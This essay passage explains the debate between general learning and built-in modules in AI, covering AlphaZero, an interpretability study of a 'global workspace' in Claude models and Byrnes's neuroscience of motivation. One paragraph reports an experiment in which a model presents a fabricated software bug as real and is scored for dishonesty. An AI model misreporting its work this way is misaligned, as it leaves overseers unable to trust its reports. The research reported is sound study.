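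The essay allows more built-in structure than people often assume. Sutton names two methods that keep improving with more computation, learning and search, where search means trying out many possible moves or solutions. He also mentions that modern vision networks still use convolution, a design that applies the same pattern detector everywhere in an image. He objects to building in the contents of minds, such as particular ways to think about space, objects or other agents. A designed module for general search is therefore compatible with the bitter lesson, but not with the view that a learning core is enough by itself.

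Answers are also easy to check in all four of Sutton's cases. A game has a winner, and a recording has a correct transcript. Much of the work in an ordinary job is harder to check, so the pattern may carry over to it more slowly.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind removed human knowledge from its Go programs in stages. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the original AlphaGo first learned from databases of games, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then introduced AlphaZero, which did without two more kinds of help.

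One was the symmetry of the Go board. Rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change who is winning, so AlphaGo Zero trained on eight versions of each position and also rotated or reflected positions at random while it searched. The other was a set of search settings tuned for Go. AlphaZero ignored the symmetries and used almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), though the researchers trained a separate network for each game. They then played 100 games against a leading program in each:

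| Game | AlphaZero's opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | – | 40 |

Removing the Go knowledge evidently did not ruin the program. But the 60–40 result does not show that the symmetries were useless, because AlphaZero differed from its predecessor in other ways. DeepMind had also trained its strongest version of AlphaGo Zero for far longer than the version AlphaZero played in this match. AlphaZero needed a great deal of computation, with 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the practice games.

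AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search, which explores possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, v. The search then plays out many simulated continuations. It favours moves that it has tried less often, that the network considers likely and that have led to good positions so far. How often it tried each move gives a second set of probabilities, **π**, which is usually better than the network's first guess. When the game ends, the rules supply the actual result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this error:

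l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong winner. The second is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the weights from growing too big. If the network gives a move a probability of 10% but the search spends 60% of its simulations on it, training raises the network's probability for that move. The next search then starts from a better guess and can look further ahead.

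DeepMind described this as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, thought this was an exaggeration. He treats the abilities of any person or machine as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here, *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate representations, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A blank slate would have no innate representations or knowledge and only a minimal innate algorithm, such as a rule for adjusting weights. But DeepMind's programmers built tree search, convolutional layers, the structure of the board and the rules into their Go programs. An earlier DeepMind system that played Atari video games was closer to a blank slate. It received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, and it had no tree search. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried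 this system on Go and failed, though he had no evidence. He concluded that AlphaGo owed part of its strength to its extra built-in structure.

AlphaZero was not a blank slate. Its error formula strengthens Marcus's point about tree search, because the network learns its moves by imitating the search. But AlphaZero did without symmetry methods even in Go, where they are valid, and still beat the program that had them. This weakens Marcus's assumption that DeepMind left them out of chess because they would do harm there. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, planned its moves with a learned model of the game instead of the rules, but it kept the tree search. The part MuZero kept was both a general method, as Sutton would expect, and a designed module, as Marcus had said.

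### The case for building more in

Marcus's wider argument starts from the innate structure of animal brains. The basic structure of the newborn brain developed even when researchers blocked the signals between neurons. Human fetuses late in pregnancy can tell an upright face from an upside-down one, and infants can keep track of objects. Marcus accepts that children learn, and he thinks much of what is innate may be learning mechanisms. He disagrees with Sutton mainly about how specific those mechanisms have to be.

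He proposed ten things that engineers should consider building into AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV*, reprints the list, which includes:

- representations of objects and of what one can do with them;
- a grasp of causality;
- a way to represent places, paths and obstacles;
- operations over variables, which are procedures that work on whatever item fills a given role;
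- the distinction between a type and a token, such as dogs in general and one particular dog;
- an ability to weigh costs against benefits.

In a public debate with Marcus in October 2017, LeCun said that none of the ten had to be innate. This is consistent with his proposed architecture of separate components, because engineers can decide which parts a system has and still let each part learn its own contents.

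Brooks agreed with Marcus that AI would probably advance faster if engineers built some important modules ahead of time. One of his examples was colour constancy, the ability to see that an object keeps its colour when the light changes, which he thought a system would not naturally learn from pictures on the internet. He also asked whether advocates of machine learning would want their payroll department to replace its spreadsheet with a neural network trained on millions of spreadsheets.

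General learning systems have done much better at language than this advice would suggest. Brooks set AI researchers the goal of matching a four-year-old, who can follow a conversation for many minutes, understand incomplete sentences and talk about hypothetical situations. He wrote that no existing system came close. LLMs now do all of this in writing, although nobody built a grammar or Marcus's ten items into them. Marcus had also complained that AlphaGo could not answer simple questions about a game, such as whether the board was symmetrical or where to play to lose territory. An LLM can at least attempt such questions without being retrained.

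The payroll example has held up better. When an LLM has to do exact calculations, developers commonly let it write and run an ordinary program, so a designed tool outside the network does the arithmetic.

LLMs also have built-in structure. Engineers designed the transformer, including its attention mechanism, which lets the network retrieve information from any earlier point in a text. This structure helps the network handle sequences but contains nothing about objects or causes. In terms of Marcus's equation, developers kept r and k small and made e enormous. The success of LLMs shows that a general learner can acquire language from enough examples. But an LLM reads far more words than any child hears, so its success doesn't show that children learn the same way, or that the method will work where examples are scarce.

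### How specialised parts form in training

Specialised parts form gradually, as training corrects errors. Suppose a network is learning to predict text, some of which is in French. The process might go like this:

1. At the start, one unit happens to respond slightly more to French words than to others.
2. Knowing that a text is French helps to predict the next word. Training therefore strengthens the unit's response to French, along with its influence on the prediction of French words.
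3. The unit now prevents many errors on French text, so other units have less to correct there. Their weights change mainly in response to other errors.
4. Later layers start to use the French signal for their own purposes, such as choosing punctuation. Changing the signal would now cause errors in many places, so training tends to keep it stable.

Specialisation in trained networks is messier than a division into separate modules, because a function usually depends on many units and one unit can take part in many functions. Tasks that need the same calculation can share units, but tasks that interfere with each other tend to end up using different ones, because interference causes errors.

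To test whether a network has developed a module during training, researchers switch off some units, or subtract a pattern of activity, and see which abilities disappear. If the network loses one ability but keeps others, the lost ability depends on what they removed. Neurologists learn from strokes in a similar way.

The parts of a network also have to exchange information. In the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on the inner workings of language models, describes how a common format for this might arise. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up many facts about him, including basketball and Chicago, before it is clear which will be needed. Several later circuits might use the fact about basketball, so it is efficient to represent it in the same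 form for all of them, as a particular pattern of activity across many units.

Nothing in advance specifies which pattern the circuits should use, and Nanda's guess is that training selects one by its effect on the output. In many contexts, the model will eventually output "basketball", so training repeatedly favours a pattern that makes this word more likely. Training strengthens other candidate patterns in some contexts and weakens them in others, and these effects cancel out.

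### A workspace that nobody designed

A format that many circuits can read resembles a global workspace, which, as Section 1 mentioned, engineers have deliberately added to AI systems. The psychologist Bernard Baars first proposed the global workspace as a theory of the human mind. On this theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialised processors that operate in parallel and exchange little information directly. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all of them. The person can then talk about that information, keep it in mind and use it for an unfamiliar task. Other brain activity, such as keeping one's balance, goes on outside the workspace.

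In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported something similar inside Anthropic's Claude models. They looked for concepts that a model was ready to put into words, even if it never did. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each word or word fragment it reads, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. The researchers measured how a small change to the list at layer ℓ affects the final list, both for the same word and for later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

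J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

Here, h_ℓ is the list of numbers at layer ℓ, and h_final is the list from which the model chooses its next word. Multiplying h_ℓ by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the activity at layer ℓ tends to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging matters because some activity leads to a word only in one particular text. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens and the set of patterns it finds the J-space.

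These patterns should affect what a model says because of how they are defined. The researchers tested five properties of a workspace to find out whether the patterns do more.

The researchers first tested whether the model can report the contents of the J-space. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby one, the model answered "rugby". They also split the model's representations of concepts into the part inside the J-space, which made up only 6–7% of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

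Next, the researchers tested whether instructions could change the contents of the J-space. When they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared there. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared, then "seven". None of these words appeared in the copied sentence.

To test reasoning, they asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

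The fourth property tested was whether different processes can use the same contents. Replacing "France" with "China" correctly changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. This looks like operations over variables, one of the items on Marcus's list, since several operations worked on whatever country occupied the slot. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times when the researchers doubled its strength. The lens also shows only which concepts are active, not how they relate to each other, so it would not distinguish a dog chasing a cat from a cat chasing a dog.

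Finally, the researchers tested whether routine processing bypasses the J-space. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the Spanish pattern with the French one. The model then identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The information it used to write Spanish was evidently separate from the information it used to talk about Spanish.

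A broader lesion test removed the ten most active J-space patterns at every position across a range of layers. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions that required two steps of reasoning fell almost to zero. The model's translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. It remained almost as good at judging whether a text was positive or negative and at answering factual multiple-choice questions. It did better on mathematical problems when it wrote out its reasoning, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text.

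All this is good evidence that training produced a specialised function. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the brain theory, stress in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the original architecture had no such division and that nothing in the training explicitly encouraged one. Nanda reproduced the core findings in an independently developed model, Qwen 3.6 27B, so they are unlikely to be peculiar to Claude. He is convinced that models have a working space for intermediate results, but not of every detail in the original paper, and he takes no firm position on whether this space resembles the workspace in the brain.

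The J-space only partly resembles the workspace proposed for the brain. That workspace connects separate specialised processors, and Gurnee and colleagues did not show that Claude has any. Information in the brain also circulates through loops, which can keep a thought active, while a transformer passes it through its layers once for each word it produces. Dehaene and Naccache add that they expect the brain to have special neurons with long connections for broadcasting, whereas the J-space consists of patterns in ordinary units that also carry other information. The J-space is therefore an emergent module in a loose sense, because it has a distinct function but no separate place in the network.

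The theory also includes "ignition", in which information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. The researchers tested this by feeding the model blends of two country names. Early layers represented the two countries roughly in proportion to the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the activity switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache consider this a step towards demonstrating ignition, though they had wanted clearer evidence of competition between ideas.

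Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI could be conscious, raise a more basic doubt in the external commentary. They accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations, which it can report and reason with. But those representations might reach the rest of the network by many unrelated routes and so not form one unified workspace. J-space patterns influence many circuits, but this does not rule out unrelated routes, because the lens selects patterns for their influence. Nobody has yet found the mechanism that determines what enters the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether any of this involves subjective experience.

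### Designed parts and training signals

Engineers build a visible kind of modularity, called mixture of experts, into many LLMs. Some layers contain many small networks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each word or word fragment. If a layer has 64 experts of equal size and the router picks two, the layer stores 32 times as many expert weights as it uses for any one word or fragment. The model can therefore hold more knowledge without a matching increase in the computation needed to run it.

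Engineers choose the number of experts and how the router selects them, and training determines what each expert does. Despite the name, engineers don't usually assign one expert to law and another to chemistry. An expert that happens to do well early in training can get more words to process, improve faster and so get even more, while others learn little. To discourage this, developers often add a penalty for uneven use to the training error. In these networks, specialisation emerges during training, but it needs a division into experts that engineers design, and sometimes its own training signal.

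Mixture of experts adds capacity, not a function such as planning or motivation, so its success is weak evidence on whether those functions need modules. Designed workspaces would be a closer comparison. Before the Claude study, AI researchers had proposed transformers with a built-in shared workspace, a bottleneck through which the parts of the network have to communicate. The J-space shows that a model can acquire some of the same abilities without a built-in workspace. A designed workspace might still be more reliable or need less training, but only a comparison between otherwise similar models with and without one could settle that.

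The J-space also illustrates the difference between a function that forms unaided and one that needs its own training signal. A model that had only learned to predict text already had a J-space, but that J-space did not represent any particular speaker's point of view. Later training, in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, added one. After that training, the assistant's reactions, such as concern about safety, appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading the user's message.

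In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues changed what entered the J-space. They interrupted recorded tasks partway through and trained Haiku 4.5 to answer a question about its conduct by referring to ethical principles, then tested it on other tasks without interrupting it. On a test in which an earlier step had fabricated a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 meant admitting the fabrication and 1 meant presenting the bug as real. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" now appeared in the J-space before the model answered. When the researchers removed these and similar patterns, the score rose back to 0.22. The researchers had supplied a training signal that ordinary text prediction lacked, without designing a module for honesty.

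### When to expect a function to emerge

The models in the Claude study learned to hold an intermediate result and pass it to whichever process needs it, without a module designed for the purpose. Flexible reasoning requires this ability, so the study is at least a partial counterexample to the argument that engineers will have to build into AI any function humans need in order to think.

Training will not necessarily produce every other function. A function can emerge only if the architecture can support it and forming it reduces the errors that training measures. Predicting text constantly rewards a model for working out what the text leaves unsaid, so training strongly favoured developing a place for intermediate results. It gives a model much less reason to remember last week's conversation, because the training texts are mostly separate documents. Dehaene and Naccache mention that Claude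 lacks an enduring memory of past events.

A reward function cannot emerge in this way, because training depends on it from the start. AlphaZero discovered common chess openings by itself, but its designers supplied the rule for scoring wins and losses. Without that rule, training could not have distinguished better weights from worse ones. A network can learn goals of its own, or learn to predict rewards, but only once it has an initial standard of success.

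## How the brain produces motivation

Engineers write the reward function of an AI that learns by reinforcement. Natural selection played the equivalent role in animals, producing innate drives such as hunger, thirst and an aversion to pain. It isn't obvious how these drives lead to the things people want. Someone may spend years trying to get out of debt, although no gene can refer to debt. Steven Byrnes has developed a detailed account of how the brain forms such desires from innate drives. Parts of it are standard neuroscience, but much of it is his own hypothesis.

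### Two subsystems

Byrnes thinks one part of the brain, the Learning Subsystem, learns from scratch. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the basal ganglia. Genes determine its layout and learning rules, and experience determines the rest.

The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains specific rules that evolved for a particular species. Byrnes compares them to the code in tax software that implements individual tax rules. For example, a mouse has one brainstem circuit that detects a dark shape growing larger overhead, which is often a bird of prey, and another that makes the mouse run. The first connects directly to the second, so the mouse can escape without having learned about birds.

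The Steering Subsystem also sends signals that train the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes thinks this is why the cortex of a squirrel and the cortex of a human each learn behaviour useful to their own species, even if the two learn in much the same way. In his deliberately simplified example, the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's brainstem rewards gaining social status.

Adam Marblestone, who supports this theory, explains in an essay for the magazine Asterisk why the brain cannot simply reward survival and reproduction. Those rewards would come too late, since an animal that failed to survive would die before it could learn from the failure. Evolution therefore had to supply intermediate rewards. Food and warmth are obvious ones, but animals also find play and exploration rewarding, which helps them learn skills they will need later.

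Byrnes thinks intelligence depends mostly on the size of the Learning Subsystem. As evidence, he compares the share of brain volume taken up by the telencephalon, which contains the cortex and much of the basal ganglia, in different animals. The share is 87% in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in some parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. This pattern fits his theory, but it would also fit the view that the telencephalon is full of innate programs.

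Byrnes thinks that the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, had simple versions of both his subsystems, and that the two have grown more elaborate together ever since. The subsystems resemble the "triune brain", a popular theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which evolution added an emotional layer and then a rational one to a reptile's brain. Byrnes considers that theory wrong. The earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers.

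The hypothalamus and brainstem are well known to contain many innate circuits. The claim that nearly everything else learns from scratch is much more controversial. Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* gives a rough list of who agrees and who doesn't. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly explicitly supports the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Most evolutionary psychologists, including Cosmides, Tooby and Pinker, would probably reject it. Others think evolution "pretrained" the cortex, giving it some useful abilities at birth that experience then improves.

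### Why each subsystem needs its own senses

If the cortex learns from scratch, innate fears are hard to explain. A person's visual cortex will probably come to contain neurons that respond to spiders, but which neurons do so depends on that person's experience. The genome therefore cannot specify a connection from those neurons to a fear reaction.

Byrnes concludes that the Steering Subsystem needs its own sensory processing, with fixed detectors that genes can connect to fixed reactions. The brain does have two systems for some senses. Signals from the eyes go to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that responds quickly to movement, faces and threats. Taste has one centre in the cortex and another in the brainstem. Byrnes thinks the two systems do different jobs and says he would put both into an AI, whereas the neuroscientist David Linden has cited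 this duplication as an example of clumsy design by evolution.

Fruit fly brains are organised similarly. Smell information goes both to the mushroom body, where flies learn what a smell means, and to the lateral horn, which handles innate responses. This supports Byrnes's explanation, since insects and mammals both have the two pathways despite having separated hundreds of millions of years ago.

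The innate detectors are crude. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, another of Byrnes's articles, describes them as picking up simple patterns of blobs and movement. A detector that evolved because of venomous spiders will also react to centipedes and harmless spiders. It may miss a venomous spider that looks odd and stays still, and it can't recognise a mention of a spider in a sentence.

A reader of *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor* suggested a compromise in which genes fix a few connections in a network that otherwise learns. The network would have some useful reactions at birth and could improve them later. Byrnes doubts that any part of the human brain works like this, though he mentions a possible case in the fruit fly. He argues that it would make little difference to his theory, because nearly all the information in the adult network would still come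 from learning, and that learning would still need training signals.

### How a sentence becomes frightening

Suppose somebody says, "There's a spider on your back." The listener tenses up at once, without having seen or felt anything. In Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Marblestone explains how Byrnes's theory accounts for this. The process would go roughly like this:

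1. Earlier in the listener's life, something small and dark runs towards them. An innate detector in the brainstem responds, and they flinch.
2. At about the same time, the cortex represents many other things, including the animal's legs, the concept "spider", the word for it and the room.
3. A group of neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, receives all this information and learns to predict the flinch. Connections from neurons that were active just before the flinch get stronger, and those from neurons that don't help to predict it get weaker.
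4. After some experience, activity in the cortex's "spider" neurons is enough to make the predictor respond, even if the innate detector doesn't.
5. The listener hears the sentence. Understanding it activates the same "spider" neurons, and the predictor's output sets off the innate reaction.

Patel objected that nobody had ever trained the brain to fear that sentence. Marblestone answered that the predictor can generalise because it has access to the cortex's concepts, and the concept "spider" is active whether the person sees a spider, reads about one or enters a room where one might be. The brainstem detector receives only simple visual features, so it can at most react to things that look alike.

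Byrnes calls such a group of neurons a short-term predictor. It has three kinds of connection. The context is all the information that might be useful, the output is the prediction, and the supervisor is a signal that shows a fraction of a second later what the output should have been. Learning reduces the difference between the last two:

error = supervisor − output

If the predictor outputs 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the person then flinches fully, the error is 0.8, and the predictor should respond more strongly in similar situations. This is supervised learning, which is usually faster than reinforcement learning because the signal specifies the right answer, not just how well things went.

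The method could easily link the wrong things. If a person is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears, the predictor might learn to treat the singer as a sign of danger. Byrnes suggests that the innate detector prevents this by also drawing the person's eyes and attention to the spider. The daydream stops, and the predictor learns mainly from what the person is now looking at.

He thinks the brain has hundreds or thousands of these predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors when they judge what a person is thinking. Each predicts a different signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as goosebumps, crying or the taste of salt. One might learn that the thought of kittens shivering in cold rain tends to come before tears. Actors could use this to make themselves cry by imagining something sad.

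The same mechanism could connect social instincts to things that did not exist when those instincts evolved. Marblestone imagines feeling ashamed if Yann LeCun heard him describe LeCun's theory badly on a podcast. No innate circuit can recognise LeCun or a podcast, but the Steering Subsystem may have simple ways to detect friendliness or high status in other people. A predictor could learn which of the cortex's concepts go with those signals, so that the thought of LeCun being annoyed would produce shame.

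It is well established that animals learn to react with fear to a harmless signal that regularly comes before something unpleasant, and that the amygdala is important for this. Byrnes hypothesises that the brain has a large set of Thought Assessors. He calls his belief in the innate detectors and predictors "rock-solid", is somewhat less sure about the role of attention, and considers his explanations of particular social instincts speculative. Marblestone thinks the theory has support from neuroscience but is "far from validated in its details". He also told Patel that it is hard to say what the next experiment should be.

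### From a reaction to a decision

To explain how people plan, rather than just react quickly to something like a spider, Byrnes gives a special role to one Thought Assessor, which predicts valence, meaning how good or bad a thought is overall. The cortex produces a thought, such as "I'll go to the gym," and the Thought Assessors predict what it would lead to. The Steering Subsystem combines these predictions with information about the body, such as hunger or pain, and sends back a final valence. A thought with positive valence lasts longer and can control what the person does, while a thought with negative valence fades and is replaced by another.

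Byrnes gives the example of being downstairs, feeling cold and deciding to fetch a sweater. The sweater will feel pleasant, but fetching it takes thirty seconds, during which nothing pleasant happens. In his account, the Steering Subsystem has no information of its own about how well the plan is going, so it adopts the positive prediction and the person keeps walking. Once the sweater is on, the brainstem detects the warmth and uses that instead of the prediction, and any difference between the two trains the predictor. Because the plan stays in mind throughout, the brain can link the warmth directly to the idea of fetching the sweater, without working back through every step on the stairs.

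The innate circuits can also overrule a learned prediction. In the Dead Sea salt experiment, rats learned that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of extremely salty water into the mouth, and they avoided the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats salt-deficient. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached it eagerly, although it had never led to anything they liked. If the brain stored only one value for the lever, the rats would have needed new experience to change it. According to Byrnes, one predictor still signalled something bad while another signalled salt, and the hypothalamus and brainstem, which could detect the deficiency, gave priority to the salt.

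On this view, an explicit goal is a learned thought that innate drives make attractive, even when the goal seems opposed to those drives. When a prisoner goes on hunger strike for freedom, Byrnes thinks both the wish to eat and the wish for freedom ultimately come from innate drives, the second probably from social ones, though people often describe such a case as reason fighting instinct. He argues that any explanation of why the prisoner cares about freedom must end with something that simply feels good or bad. He has only a partial account of which innate drives are involved.

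### Dopamine and the prediction error

The best-established part of this picture concerns dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. Many dopamine neurons are in the midbrain, the upper part of the brainstem, and send signals to the striatum. In the 1990s, neuroscientists noticed that the activity of many of these neurons resembled a quantity from reinforcement learning called the reward prediction error:

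δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

r is the reward that has just arrived, V(s) is the value of the situation the animal was in, V(s′) is the value of the one it is in now, and γ makes later rewards count for less, as before. δ is zero if things turn out as expected, positive if they turn out better, and negative if they turn out worse.

In a typical experiment, a light comes on at unpredictable times, and a monkey gets a drop of juice shortly afterwards. Suppose that the juice is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. The formula then gives:

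| Event | r | γV(s′) | V(s) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives before the monkey has learned anything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The light comes on after learning | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The expected juice arrives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The expected juice does not arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Recordings from monkeys show much the same pattern. Dopamine neurons fire rapidly when the juice is a surprise. After training, they respond to the light and hardly at all to the juice. If the juice doesn't come, they fire less than usual at the moment it was due.

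The prediction error is also useful for learning. After each event, the learner can adjust the old value by a fraction, α, of the error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

If α is 0.1, the value of the light rises from 0 to 0.1 after the first drop of juice. The next error is 0.9, so the value rises to 0.19, and it continues towards 1 in smaller and smaller steps. Once the light has value, anything that reliably comes before the light can gain value in the same way.

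The formula explains how an animal learns to want things that lead to juice, but not why juice is a reward. In Byrnes's account, the reward r comes from the Steering Subsystem, which can detect that the animal is thirsty.

Byrnes also disagrees with the textbook definition of value as the sum of all future rewards. A stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20. He thinks values in the brain are closer to a prediction of the next reward or punishment, whenever it comes. This is a minority view, and he says it matters little for the larger theory.

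Dopamine probably also carries more than a single prediction error. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of the fruit fly's brain, and Marblestone reports that it has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. Each kind sends signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body and can respond to a different combination of the fly's internal state and outside events. If dopamine only signalled whether things were going better or worse than expected, one kind should be enough. Marblestone and Byrnes see the 20 kinds as evidence that brains train many predictors separately. The fly's wiring fits this view well, but it does not show that mammals have hundreds or thousands of such predictors.

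Songbirds show that the reward itself can depend on learning. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult tutor's song and then practises thousands of times until his own song resembles it. In some experiments, researchers play noise over part of the song so that the bird hears an apparent mistake. Certain dopamine neurons fire less after the mistake, and they fire more when an expected mistake doesn't happen. No food or other outside reward is involved. According to Asterisk, these signals correct errors when the bird practises alone, but the same circuits suppress them when he sings to a potential mate.

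A fixed brainstem circuit could not contain the tutor's song, because each bird learns a different one. Some learned part of the brain must compare the bird's memory of the song with its own singing and pass on the result. Marblestone suggests that this part works like a Thought Assessor, trained first to judge the song and then used to train the singing. This is plausible, but the experiments do not show that a predictor like the one Byrnes describes makes the comparison.

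### What animals and people lose

If motivation depends on its own parts of the brain, damage to those parts should sometimes remove it and leave other abilities intact. One example is mice that geneticists altered so that they cannot make dopamine. The geneticists disabled an enzyme needed to make dopamine, then restored the enzyme in cells that use it to make a related chemical. The mice look normal at birth, but a few weeks later they barely move and stop eating, and they starve even with food beside them. After an injection of L-DOPA, which the brain can turn into dopamine without the missing enzyme, they begin to move and eat within minutes.

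The rapid recovery shows that the mice had developed the circuits for walking and feeding but lacked something that makes them use those circuits. Signalling prediction errors cannot be dopamine's only function, because a mouse that merely learned slowly would not starve beside its food. But the mice have trouble starting almost any movement, as people with severe Parkinson's disease do, so the experiment does not clearly separate dopamine's role in motivation from its role in movement.

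People with auto-activation deficit, a rare condition, do little unless prompted, though they are not paralysed and can often reason and remember almost normally. The condition usually follows damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, for example from a lack of oxygen or carbon monoxide poisoning. Patients may sit for hours without doing or saying anything, and some report that their minds are empty. They respond appropriately when someone asks them a question or tells them to do something, but usually go back to doing nothing when the prompting stops.

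These patients show that a person can be able to do a task and still hardly ever start one, but they are not evidence that motivation is located in the Steering Subsystem. The damage is often in the striatum, which Byrnes assigns to the Learning Subsystem, or in the pallidum, a neighbouring structure that contributes to steering in Marblestone's version. Breaking the connection between the two subsystems would have the same effect as losing the drives themselves. These patients may still find lying in bed uncomfortable, but the discomfort no longer makes them get up.

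A patient known as S.M., who has no working amygdala, shows a more selective loss. Byrnes describes her as more or less lacking negative social emotions, although she has general intelligence. This suggests that the brain has several sources of motivation, and that a person can lose some and keep the rest.

Experiments on animals without a cortex show that it is not necessary for basic drives or for acting on them. In a discussion under his article on the short-term predictor, Byrnes cites a 1982 study by Carter, Witt, Kolb and Whishaw of rats whose cortex had been removed in infancy. The rats appeared to suckle normally and grew into healthy adults. Other experiments have found that such rats eat, groom themselves, play and mate, though their behaviour differs in detail from that of normal rats. Byrnes calls this evidence suggestive, not conclusive, because the rats keep the striatum, amygdala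 and other parts that learn.

The reader who had suggested the compromise also doubted that the brainstem could produce anything so complicated. Opossums are born after only 11 to 13 days of gestation, then climb to their mother's pouch and attach to a teat, which seems to require finding a route around obstacles. Byrnes replied that a newborn might only need to move towards a stronger smell and turn at random when something blocks the way. He had watched videos of newborn mice and thought he could write a short program that did as well, but admitted this was not a very scientific test.

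Even an animal with a very small nervous system can change its behaviour according to need. In *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, the computational neuroscientist Suri describes the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no cortex. A hungry worm is more willing than a well-fed one to cross an unpleasant barrier to reach food. Suri argues that the conscious feeling of being motivated may therefore accompany an action without causing it. The worm's behaviour supports only the weaker claim that motivated action does not need a rich inner experience. The feeling may still affect how people act.

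### Where the brain keeps its variety

Byrnes's theory also predicts that the brain's learning system should have fewer types of cell than its system of innate rules. A learning system can repeat a few types of cell many times, because experience supplies the details. Innate rules should need many special circuits, and therefore probably many types of cell.

In 2023, researchers published several atlases of the mouse brain. They measured which genes were active in individual cells, grouped similar cells into types and recorded where each type occurred. In the atlas by Fei Chen and colleagues, which Marblestone cites, a disproportionate number of the types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and rest of the brainstem. The cortex is much larger but has fewer types than its size would suggest.

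The theory predicts that the hypothalamus and brainstem will have many cell types, but they might have them for other reasons. Both also control breathing, blood pressure, body temperature and hormones, which might require many cell types even if neither structure trained the cortex. The number of cell types in a region is also weak evidence of how much information about the world its circuits contain. The variety of cell types is stronger evidence that these regions contain a lot of innate machinery than that the machinery produces training signals.

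Experiments on mice are good evidence that the hypothalamus produces their social drives. Catherine Dulac's group at Harvard found neurons there that make isolation unpleasant, lead the animal to seek company and increase its social contact after a reunion. David Anderson's group at Caltech found a different set that combines the mouse's current drive with physical contact to control mating. Byrnes points out that the hypothalamus has cell groups for both aggression and parenting, so friendly motives do not seem to come from a higher part of the brain than hostile ones. Byrnes expects the hypothalamus to produce social drives in humans too, but the link from such cells to human shame or a sense of justice is still conjecture.

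### Whether the cortex has goals of its own

Jeff Hawkins divides the brain similarly but draws a different conclusion about AI. In his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argues that the neocortex, the six-layered part of the cortex, learns a model of the world, while goals and values come from what he calls the old brain. He therefore thinks that a machine that copied only the neocortex would not want to survive or gain power unless somebody gave it that motive, so catastrophic accidents with AI are unlikely.

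Byrnes agrees that a cortex alone would have no goals, but thinks nobody would want to build one that way. In his view, a working agent needs both subsystems, so its safety depends on which drives its designers add, a question he says Hawkins neglects. A reader objected that building a cortex almost by itself might be sensible if something quite unlike biological drives, such as written instructions, could direct it. This objection weakens Byrnes's inference from animals to machines, but not his account of animals.

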